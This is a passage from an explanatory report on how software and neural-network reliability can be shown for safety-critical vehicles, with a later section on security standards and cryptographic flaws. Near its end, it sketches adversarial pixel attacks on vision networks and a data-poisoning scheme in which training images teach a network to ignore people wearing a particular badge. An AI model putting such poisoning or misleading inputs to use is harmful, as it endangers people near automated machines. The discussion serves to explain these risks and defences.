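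Regulators could make the stopping point less arbitrary by naming events that every operator has to analyse for its whole fleet, such as a power cut or the loss of the mobile network. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman similarly said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis would respond properly to an earthquake. A list of required events would still leave out those nobody has imagined, but it would at least make each company consider what happens when all of its vehicles meet the same problem on the same day.

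## Whether very low failure rates can be shown

Besides planning for events such as power cuts and earthquakes, a company has to show how often its vehicles will fail in normal operation. Engineers have argued for decades about whether anyone can demonstrate an extremely low failure rate before a product enters service. Some rely on a demanding development process, because no practical test can confirm a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Others want measured performance and doubt that good records of the process can replace it. Neural networks have made the dispute more pressing, because their developers expect some errors to remain whatever process they follow.

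### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system runs for n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is:

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

The higher the rate, the less likely the clean run. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the probability to 5 percent and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

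Testers who see no failures in n hours can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n per hour. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours at 95 percent confidence, they need about 3 billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years of running a single unit. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7 and they need another 1.7 billion hours. If the developers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly the count starts again.

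Many copies can share the work. The last column below assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day.

| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 82 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 820 years |

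The last row is the usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just meets this target has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems.

IEC 61508 contains the same arithmetic, in a non-binding annex on software that already has a service history. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its figures, which include 3 billion failure-free hours for continuous functions at SIL 4. Functions that act only on demand are easier to test, because testers can create the demands. The yard truck's braking may fail on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. Showing this takes 6,000 demands without a failure, or four months of testing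 at 50 demands a day.

### Ten billion hours, or three programs

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1991; journal version 1993), is the best-known version of the argument that very low failure rates cannot feasibly be measured by testing. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies under test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. One failure would not reliably distinguish the system from one ten times worse, so Butler and Finelli calculated that testers should wait for three, which would take 10,000 copies about 342 years.

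Butler and Finelli also calculated how much the old hope of redundant programs depends on independence. Suppose that three teams write the same program and the aircraft follows the majority. Each version gives a wrong answer once in a million executions and runs once a second, or 3,600 times an hour. The system fails only when at least two versions are wrong together. If they fail independently, the probability of this in one hour is about:

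3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸

That is 1 in 100 million, and testers could confirm the failure rate of each version in about five weeks. But without independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability lies somewhere between zero and:

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻²

The upper limit is 1 in 100, a million times worse. To narrow the range, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same low rate. A long test can also mislead them. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the two fail together once in 10 million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

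In the best-known experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two given versions would both fail on 1 input in 4 million, but they actually both fail on 1 in 4,000, even if the teams worked separately.

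Redundant programs can still be worth having. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's analysis, based on the Knight and Leveson data, in which a majority vote of three versions was five to nine times more reliable than one version. But a manufacturer needs a 10,000-fold improvement to get from a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

### Fixing errors, clean runs and combined evidence

Developers normally correct the errors that testing reveals, so the failure rate falls as they work. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate this trend. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six versions. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Finding the last bug would take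 about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times normal speed.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the expected time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent errors first, so the remaining ones rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and only another long run can rule that out.

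They then considered a program that has run without any failure for t₀ hours. An observer who began with no opinion about its reliability should put the probability that it survives another t hours at:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. An observer can justify a much stronger conclusion only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, and the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief rather than on the test.

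That belief might come from the developers' record. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that probability is still only 92 percent. Confirming those ten successes would itself require long service. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a good record combined with a failure-free test supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not one stronger by several orders of magnitude.

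They advised designing plants and vehicles that don't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software fails on at least 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter target needed a separate safeguard. They criticised aviation for setting an extremely low target failure rate and then accepting inadequate evidence because nobody could show that software met the target.

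In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the argument 20 years later. Some requirements had become stricter by then. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than 1 in a billion demands, compared with 1 in 10 million for the earlier Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor trip system are easier to assess than an air traffic control network. They also objected to people citing their work in defence of DO-178B. In their view, the difficulty of showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ does not make it reasonable to certify software without any estimate of its reliability.

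### The defence of process

Daniels and Tudor, who both run software safety companies, think the statistics are often wrong for software. The bound assumes a constant failure rate, but a program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and fail on the next run. Running a million copies for an hour each also doesn't provide the same evidence as running one copy for a million hours, because none of the million copies has run for longer than an hour.

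These are good reasons to distrust a careless test, but a careful tester would include leap days and long runs. They also mean that 3 billion hours may be too few, which weakens the case for measurement without directly strengthening the case for process. To support process, Daniels and Tudor rely mainly on the service record of DO-178B and DO-178C, and on formal proof. In an automotive trial at Warwick, a proof-based tool found all 48 errors planted in six functions and one that nobody had planted. Human reviewers and a rival tool also found the 48, but took much longer. Tudor's company makes the proof-based tool, and the trial measured how quickly each method found errors, not how often the corrected software would fail in service.

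Proof is also of little help with an image classifier, because nobody has a complete specification for recognising a person.

### From errors per image to failures per hour

Neural networks have one advantage in this dispute, which is that they usually make enough errors to measure. The harder task is to convert an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour:

dangerous failures per hour = images per hour × errors per image × share of errors that cause a dangerous failure

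At ten images a second, the yard truck's camera takes 36,000 images an hour. If every image error were dangerous, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image. No test could confirm a rate that low, so designers make sure a single error does no harm, usually by combining several images.

Suppose that the truck hits a person only if the network misses that person in three images in a row, and that it misses 1 percent of people in any one image. If the misses were independent, the probability of three in a row would be one in a million. But images a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat and light. If the network has a 90 percent chance of repeating a miss in the next image, the probability becomes:

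0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081

That is about 8,000 times higher. In the extreme case of identical images, the network gives the same answer each time, so another image adds no information.

The measured error rate also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the network misses 0.1 percent of people in daylight and 5 percent at dusk. If 2 percent of the test images show dusk, the average miss rate is about 0.2 percent. If 30 percent of the truck's work in December takes place at dusk, the average rises to 1.6 percent, eight times higher, even though the network is unchanged. The developers could correct for this if they had measured dusk separately, but not for a change they never thought to measure, such as new uniforms.

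### A No Entry sign and twelve images

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how engineers could work backward from a safety target to the error rate allowed for a neural network. Its example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards an area marked with a No Entry sign. The pilots also watch for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation rules permit once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this permitted rate among the parts of the system and accounting for the number of signs on a typical flight, Pai allows the sign detector to fail on 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

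The detector gets 12 images of a sign in the time available. A short conventional program confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so the detector fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If m is the probability of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The detector just meets its target when m is 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, where the network misses one image in ten, the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000.

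Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can assume independence when setting the requirements, as long as they don't assume it when verifying them. They would instead test the finished detector on real image sequences. This is reasonable, but it makes the requirement for single images much less informative. Suppose that 1 sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. The miss rate per image rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to detect with an ordinary test set. But the detector now fails on at least 10 in 10,000 signs, which is at least five times the limit.

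Engineers would therefore have to test the detector on whole encounters with signs. By the zero-failure bound, they need 15,000 encounters without a miss to support the limit of 2 in 10,000, and repeatedly driving past the same sign would not count. An aircraft manufacturer could probably collect that many. The method works here because a missing warning is a minor failure, so the limit is fairly loose. A limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion encounters. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and notes that this makes the present requirements too optimistic.

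### The case for measuring the finished model

Supporters of measurement accept that a test can't confirm the lowest failure rates, but they argue that it still provides information about a network that development records don't. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry that it wants applicants to use six characteristics to define and demonstrate a trained model's performance. The examples in the last column apply these characteristics to the yard truck.

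| Characteristic | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data | Error in the estimated distance to a person |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | What the network reports in snow, if its domain excludes snow |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Share of people missed |
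| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 99 percent confidence that the share is below 1 percent |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Whether a speck on the lens hides a person |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images at every distance and light level |

The list contains no limits, so applicants would have to set requirements for each system and show that the installed version meets them. Assessors could then check the product itself against those requirements, but the zero-failure bound would still apply to the figures for rare errors.

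Levy and Perl propose a more ambitious scheme. A public authority would set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions that the test must cover. An assessor would then take a sample of images, alter each one many times to imitate glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise, and record the network's confidence in its best-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the assessor can use the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the test. The assessor averages these estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is below the limit, the network passes.

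The first stage is the better part of the proposal. It makes a public body state, before anyone sees the test results, how much risk it accepts, and a developer can't adjust the limit afterwards. The second stage needs no access to the network's weights, so an outside assessor could repeat it after every update.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with automatic emergency braking and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the statistics can't support that number. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion result lies six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand altered images can't show that the curve keeps its shape that far out. In one check on text with typing errors, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is very good for a network that is right 94 percent of the time, but the error is more than a million times larger than the limit. The sampling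 margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, the source of the test-set sizes for learning assurance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 percent confidence, it requires:

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.01) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images

A computer that processed a million images a second would need 84,000 years. The assessor also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so the result leaves out people the network misses even in a clean picture. Levy and Perl exclude conditions outside the chosen range and present the braking example as a proof of concept, not a test of a real vehicle. Their method seems useful for comparing networks and for estimating error rates of perhaps 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 per image.

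A third proposal sets a far looser limit. China has started work on its first international standard on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the Chinese state broadcaster CRI. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, said that an automated driving system may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that developers would then divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

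A developer needs 30,000 failure-free hours to support that limit under the zero-failure bound. The 829 Waymo cars that operated in the affected area during San Francisco's power cut could collect those hours in four days if each ran 10 hours a day. But if ten subsystems share the allowed failure rate equally, each needs 300,000 failure-free hours, unless the developer tests only the complete vehicle.

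The limit is 100,000 times less strict than aviation's 10⁻⁹. A fleet of 829 cars that only just met it would have a failure nearly every day. Li did not specify what counts as a failure, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on the definition. One failure a day is a nuisance if the car stops safely at the kerb, but the limit is far too lenient if a failure means hitting someone. Drivers in the United States kill a little more than one person per 100 million miles, or about one per 3 million hours at an average of 30 mph.

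### Adding prior confidence to a test

The most carefully worked out way to show more than a test alone can is to combine the test with an assessor's prior confidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues ask the assessor for only one judgement, such as "I am 99 percent confident that the system fails on at most 5 in 10,000 demands". They then assume the worst about everything the assessor hasn't said.

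For the yard truck, those numbers gave a failure probability of 0.0105, 21 times the target of 0.0005, because without testing, the worst case is that the truck always fails if the assessor is wrong. Fifty successful demands rule out a truck that always fails and lower the worst-case probability to 0.00057, slightly above the target, provided that the demands are typical of real ones and the testers notice every failure.

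More testing brings the result closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the assessor never claimed anything stronger. The result can go lower only if the assessor also sees some chance that the software is perfect. With a 50 percent chance of perfection and 10,000 successful demands, Bishop and colleagues' formula gives a worst case of about 3 in a million. Like Littlewood's earlier argument from perfection, this helps with a short conventional program but not with most neural networks.

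The software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough to show this. After reviewing the whole plant, engineers found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for the simpler hardware system that backed up the software. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive tests later supported it. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

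Methods of this kind can therefore support claims of around one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands for most systems, and lower failure rates for very simple software. They can't support a claim of one in a billion on judgement alone, because the assessor's doubt about the claim would also have to be smaller than one in a billion.

### Simulation

Computers can produce test hours much faster than vehicles. If 10,000 computers each simulated driving at 100 times normal speed, they would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the problem of test length, but warned that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that checks each result detects failures.

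A small doubt about the simulator can outweigh billions of simulated hours without a failure. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out some condition that makes the real vehicle fail once in 10,000 hours. This alone adds 10⁻⁷ per hour to the expected failure rate, which is a hundred times aviation's limit, and running more simulation doesn't reduce it.

How much this matters depends on what the developers simulate. They can emulate a flight computer almost exactly and feed the emulator recorded sensor values. A simulator for a camera-based driving system has to imitate wet tarmac, reflections, clothing and how distracted people walk. For such a system, simulation is better at finding failures than at showing that they are rare. If developers have checked the simulator against a lot of real driving, it might support claimed failure rates of about 1 in 10,000 or 1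 in 100,000 hours, but a claim of a lower rate would rest mainly on trust in the simulator.

### Service experience

Data from real service avoids these doubts about realism, but even the world's airliners accumulate hours slowly compared with the target. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service. If each flies 3,300 hours a year, the fleet would take about 33 years to reach 3 billion hours. The good record of certified aircraft software covers roughly that much time, but it combines many programs, several generations of aircraft and a fleet that used to be smaller. It is therefore better evidence that the industry develops software well than that any one program has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and it applies to a new program only if that program resembles the old ones.

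Learned components can't yet be assessed using this record, and frequent updates make it hard to collect a separate one for them. If a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 280,000 hours in four weeks without a failure, that supports a claim of only about one failure per 93,000 hours. If the company then installs a retrained network, the count starts again. A fleet of 10,000 cars could support a claim of about one failure per million hours in the same time.

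Service experience also accumulates too late to show that a system is safe for its first passengers. A company can limit their risk by starting with few vehicles, low speeds and a human supervisor, then relaxing these limits as operating hours accumulate. Each step then requires only a modest claim about reliability. This is easier for delivery trucks in a yard than for an airliner, which carries hundreds of people from its first commercial flight.

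### Comparison with human drivers

Carmakers often argue that a vehicle need only be safer than the human it replaces. This target is much easier to test, since people crash far more often than once in a billion hours. In the United States, police record a crash about once every 500,000 miles, or once in 17,000 hours at 30 mph. If Li's failures were crashes of this kind, a car that just met the Chinese limit would crash more often than the average American driver.

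Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver, and the total has since grown. Human drivers would have had about 200 police-recorded crashes over that distance, enough to show a large difference clearly. Waymo's own comparisons show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The comparison needs care because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that most drivers would never report to the police, and because robotaxis avoid some roads and weather. Injury crashes are a better basis for comparison than all crashes because people report them more consistently.

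Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have a 30 percent chance (e^(−1.2)) of covering Waymo's 100 million miles without a death. A robotaxi company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than the average human driver. At 30 mph, the human rate is about one death per 3 million hours, which is roughly the lowest failure rate that comparison with human drivers can support for now.

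A good average also says little about events that affect a whole fleet at once, such as the San Francisco power cut.

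## Whether the standards cover deliberate attack

Estimates of failure rates assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. Testers sample situations in proportion to how often they arise in service, but an attacker can make a rare situation common. If the truck's program fails in only one situation, an attacker who can find that situation and bring it about can raise the probability of failure on the next demand to close to 1.

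Suppose a programmer left a maintenance password of eight lower-case letters and digits in the software of the truck's radio unit. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, such passwords. A tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 89 years to try them all, and normal radio traffic would almost never contain the right one. But someone who copied the software from a scrapped truck might find the password in an afternoon, and could then use it on every truck of that model.

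Redundancy also gives less protection against attacks than against random failures. Two brake valves will rarely stick at the same time by chance, but an attacker who can send commands to both can disable both. Attacks have no stable rate to measure, because their frequency depends on who has a motive and what methods are available.

### Grading attackers instead of failures

Security standards therefore grade the capability of the attacker that a product should withstand. The best-known scheme for certifying IT products is Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408. The applicant writes a "Security Target", which specifies the product and its security functions, and an independent laboratory checks the product against it. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) count 5,394 certificates, most of which required an evaluation costing hundreds of thousands of euros.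 Evaluation Assurance Levels from 1 to 7 grade how thorough the evaluation is.

To judge a possible attack, evaluators add up points for what it would require. For an attack that replaces the truck's braking program, the count might be:

| What the attack requires | Assumed for the truck | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 4 |
| Skill | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Restricted documents | 3 |
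| Access | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |

The total of 18 falls in the "moderate" band (14 to 19). A product with this weakness could still pass the third of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis, but not the fourth. The score can go out of date. If an AI model cuts the work to a day and lets a merely proficient attacker do it, the total drops to 11, and the same product would fail the third level.

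Three sector standards adapt this idea in different ways:

| Standard | How it grades risk | What it asks of components | What it covers beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443, industrial plant | Security levels 1 to 4, by the attacker's means, skills and motivation | Listed security functions for each level, and a secure development process | Zones of equipment, joined by controlled "conduits" |
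| ISO/SAE 21434, road vehicles | Harm from an attack, set against how feasible it is | An engineering process, with few fixed techniques | The vehicle's connections, but not the company's servers |
| DO-326A, aircraft | Severity of the effect on the aircraft, set against the threat | A security process that runs alongside the safety assessment | The aircraft's connections, but not ground systems as such |

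IEC 62443 is the most prescriptive of these. At level 1, a control system has to authenticate its human users. At level 2, each user needs a separate identity, and at level 3, anyone who connects from an untrusted network needs a second form of identification. ISO/SAE 21434 instead requires a threat analysis. Engineers list what an attacker might want to control, trace the possible routes to it, and rate how feasible each route is. They may use a points system much like the one above for the rating. They then decide whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. Under a United Nations regulation that the EU and Japan apply, manufacturers need a cybersecurity management system to get new vehicle types approved.

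The safety standards, like UL 4600, mostly refer engineers elsewhere for guidance on deliberate attack. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends a security threat analysis if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and ISO 26262 requires safety and security teams to communicate.

Certifying components separately can leave the connections between them unassessed. Janovsky and Chmielewski's team found a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that its network interface was secure. A manufacturer could put that camera on the yard truck and connect it to an open wireless network, and the camera's certificate would still be valid. IEC 62443 handles this problem better than the other standards because it requires someone to divide the whole plant into zones. In the yard, the trucks and the dispatch program might form one zone and the office another, joined by a conduit that passes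 only routes and halt commands.

An attacker who takes over the dispatch program can use valid commands, without forging any messages, to halt all 20 trucks at once or route one truck past another that has stopped for a pedestrian. Analysts can look for such attacks by going through STPA's table of unsafe commands and asking which ones an intruder could cause. This method works only for equipment under one operator's authority.

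### Approved cryptography and shared weaknesses

The case for prescriptive rules is strongest in cryptography. A developer who invents a cipher can't show by testing that it is secure, because the tests show only whether the intended recipient can read the message. Security rules therefore commonly require approved algorithms, which specialists have tried for years to break, in modules that a laboratory has tested. These requirements keep out much bad amateur work, but a flaw in an approved design or a popular module makes thousands of products insecure at once.

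Janovsky and Chmielewski's team traced which certified products rely on others and found that about a dozen chips underlie more than 10 percent of all certified products. The ten most relied-upon chips affected 23 percent of valid smartcard certificates in November 2023.

One such flaw came to light in 2017. *ROCA*, by CRoCS, the research group that found the flaw, reports that a library in Infineon's security chips had generated weak keys since at least 2012, in devices certified at Common Criteria level 5 or above. Estonia's identity cards used the library. A warning went to all EU members in June, but Estonia's government did not learn that its cards had the flaw until early September, shortly before elections with online voting. In *sec-certs* (2023), Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues searched for certificates that referred to the chips in the products named in the warning. They found more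 than a hundred, but none for Estonia's cards, which used a different chip with the same library.

Evaluators missed another flaw in the same manufacturer's library for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the time one calculation took depended on secret values. Someone with expensive equipment and a few minutes of physical access could record the chip's electromagnetic signals and later work out its signing key.

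These cases don't show that certification is useless, since nobody knows how many flaws the laboratories caught. The broader data are mixed. Janovsky and Jancar's team matched certified products, excluding smartcards, with a public database of vulnerabilities. Products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a correlation of −0.28), but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). Of the vulnerabilities in certified products, 59 percent became public after certification. The correlations are only suggestive, because about one match in ten was wrong and products at higher levels may be of a different kind.

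### The findings of November and December 2026

A flaw in a library is an implementation error, which a supplier can correct. The discoveries AI models made in late 2026 concern the mathematics that the library implements.

The first concerned post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems related to "structured lattices", the mathematical basis of the US standards ML-KEM (for agreeing on keys) and ML-DSA (for signatures). A panel of cryptographers had seen the results two weeks earlier. The panel's statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concludes that the attack doesn't break either standard. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against their smallest versions. The attack is significant because it shows that enlarging the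 structured parts of these systems would increase security much more slowly than experts had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve.

The second discovery concerns cryptography already in use. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses affecting some current systems, and told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement, NSA and two other agencies denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). After assessing Anthropic's published results, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum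 standards and also urged a faster switch.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell which product standards depend on those algorithms.

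The episode still shows a limit of module testing. A laboratory checks only that a module carries out the approved algorithm correctly, so the test results stay valid even if the algorithm turns out to be weak. Similarly, MCAS carried out its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. But central approval made the response simpler. Replacement standards based on different mathematics were ready, and agencies could point everyone to the same list, whereas nobody would have known whom to warn if each manufacturer had chosen its own cipher.

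For safety engineers, the most important use of cryptography is often the signature on software updates. The yard truck should install a new braking program only if a digital signature proves that the program came from the manufacturer. Anyone who could forge that signature could replace a program built to SIL 3 with one built to no standard. NSA warns that firmware signatures, and the hardware that checks them, may be difficult to update during a device's life, and a truck bought in 2027 could still be working in 2042.

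*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but that rule does not cover factory trucks. Britain wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. The US federal deadlines for the most important systems are 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, according to Matishak and Martin. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. They can do that because they control their servers, whereas a truck maker may have to replace circuit boards in hundreds of yards. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, and an old brake controller may not have room for the new software.

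CIRG recommends standardising more designs based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, and using hybrids, in which an attacker has to break two schemes. If each scheme had an independent 5 percent chance of being broken during the truck's life, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25 percent. But as with programs written by separate teams, the failures may not be independent. An AI system that is good at attacking one scheme may also be good at attacking the other.

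### Altered inputs and poisoned data

Learned components add a weakness that cryptography can't fix, because an attacker can mislead them with inputs that arrive through the camera. A much simplified network shows how. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and reports a person if the total is high enough. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount ε, each in the direction that lowers the total, lowers it by:

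ε × Σ|wᵢ|

With 100,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and ε of 0.01 (1 percent of full brightness), the attack lowers the total by 10. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the total by about 0.03, roughly 300 times less. Real networks are more complicated, but many can be misled in a similar way. A network can therefore pass every noise test that EASA asks for and still be misled by a change that a person would hardly notice.

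An attacker can't edit the pixels in a real truck's camera images and has to change the scene instead. The National Academies report that researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers and similar modifications. The committee also describes progress on RobustBench, which measures the share of images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a fixed limit. As of its 2025 report, the best results were not much above 70 percent, so the networks still misclassified nearly 30 percent of the images. The truck's braking function is allowed only 5 failures in 10,000 demands. The benchmark result isn't an accident rate, however, because attackers in a yard have less control over the image than those in the benchmark. Robustness can be proved mathematically for narrow classes of alteration, but the committee notes that these proofs don't scale to large networks.

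Data poisoning happens earlier, before or during training. Someone with access to the training images might add pictures of people wearing a particular badge, labelled as empty yard. The network would learn to ignore anyone wearing that badge and otherwise behave normally. Testing on 26,500 untampered images would not reveal this, because none of them shows the badge. Records of where each image came from make poisoning harder, which is one reason the paperwork in learning assurance is useful. These records help less when the developer starts from a supplier's model trained on unknown data.

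Conventional safeguards help against both. A laser scanner doesn't recognize stickers or badges, so the short braking program would still stop the truck. The calculation for monitors changes, however, because the share of the network's errors that the monitor also misses no longer depends only on steam and fog. A capable attacker will try to make that share 100 percent, for example by interfering with the scanner as well.

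Standards have begun to address these attacks, mostly in general terms. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223 and later developed them into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both require developers to protect training data and document its origin, but set no minimum for robustness. ISO/IEC TS 22440 will also cover security only in general terms.

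The EU's AI Act is more specific about the threats. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. European committees are writing a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to support this requirement, but the harmonised standards as a whole are late. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements more broadly, though it exempts type-approved cars and certified aircraft equipment. It would probably cover a truck that never leaves a factory yard. The Cyber Resilience Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, and its supporting standards are also still being written. A high-risk AI product that meets this Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. If the supporting standards cover only passwords, updates and network access, and don't treat a misleading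 sticker as a security problem, a manufacturer could comply without ever testing the neural network against an attacker.

### Frozen software and urgent updates

Safety and security rules can conflict. An emergency stop should work for anyone, but a security engineer would want to verify who is sending the command. If checking a message takes a tenth of a second, a truck at full speed travels another half a metre in that time. A rule that locks an account after three wrong passwords might prevent the supervisor from stopping a truck.

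The hardest conflict between safety and security is over updates. Safety approval applies to one version of the software, so every change requires more verification. But the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally for at least five years.

Neither rule is right in every case. Suppose re-verifying a patch for the truck takes ten weeks, a rushed patch has a 2 percent chance of introducing a dangerous fault, and such a fault would do about as much harm as an attack. If attackers can reach the vulnerability over the internet and have a 1 percent chance of exploiting it each week, the risk of an attack during the wait is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent, so the manufacturer should patch at once. If an attacker first has to open the truck's casing, and the weekly chance is 0.1 percent, the risk is only about 1 percent and waiting is better.

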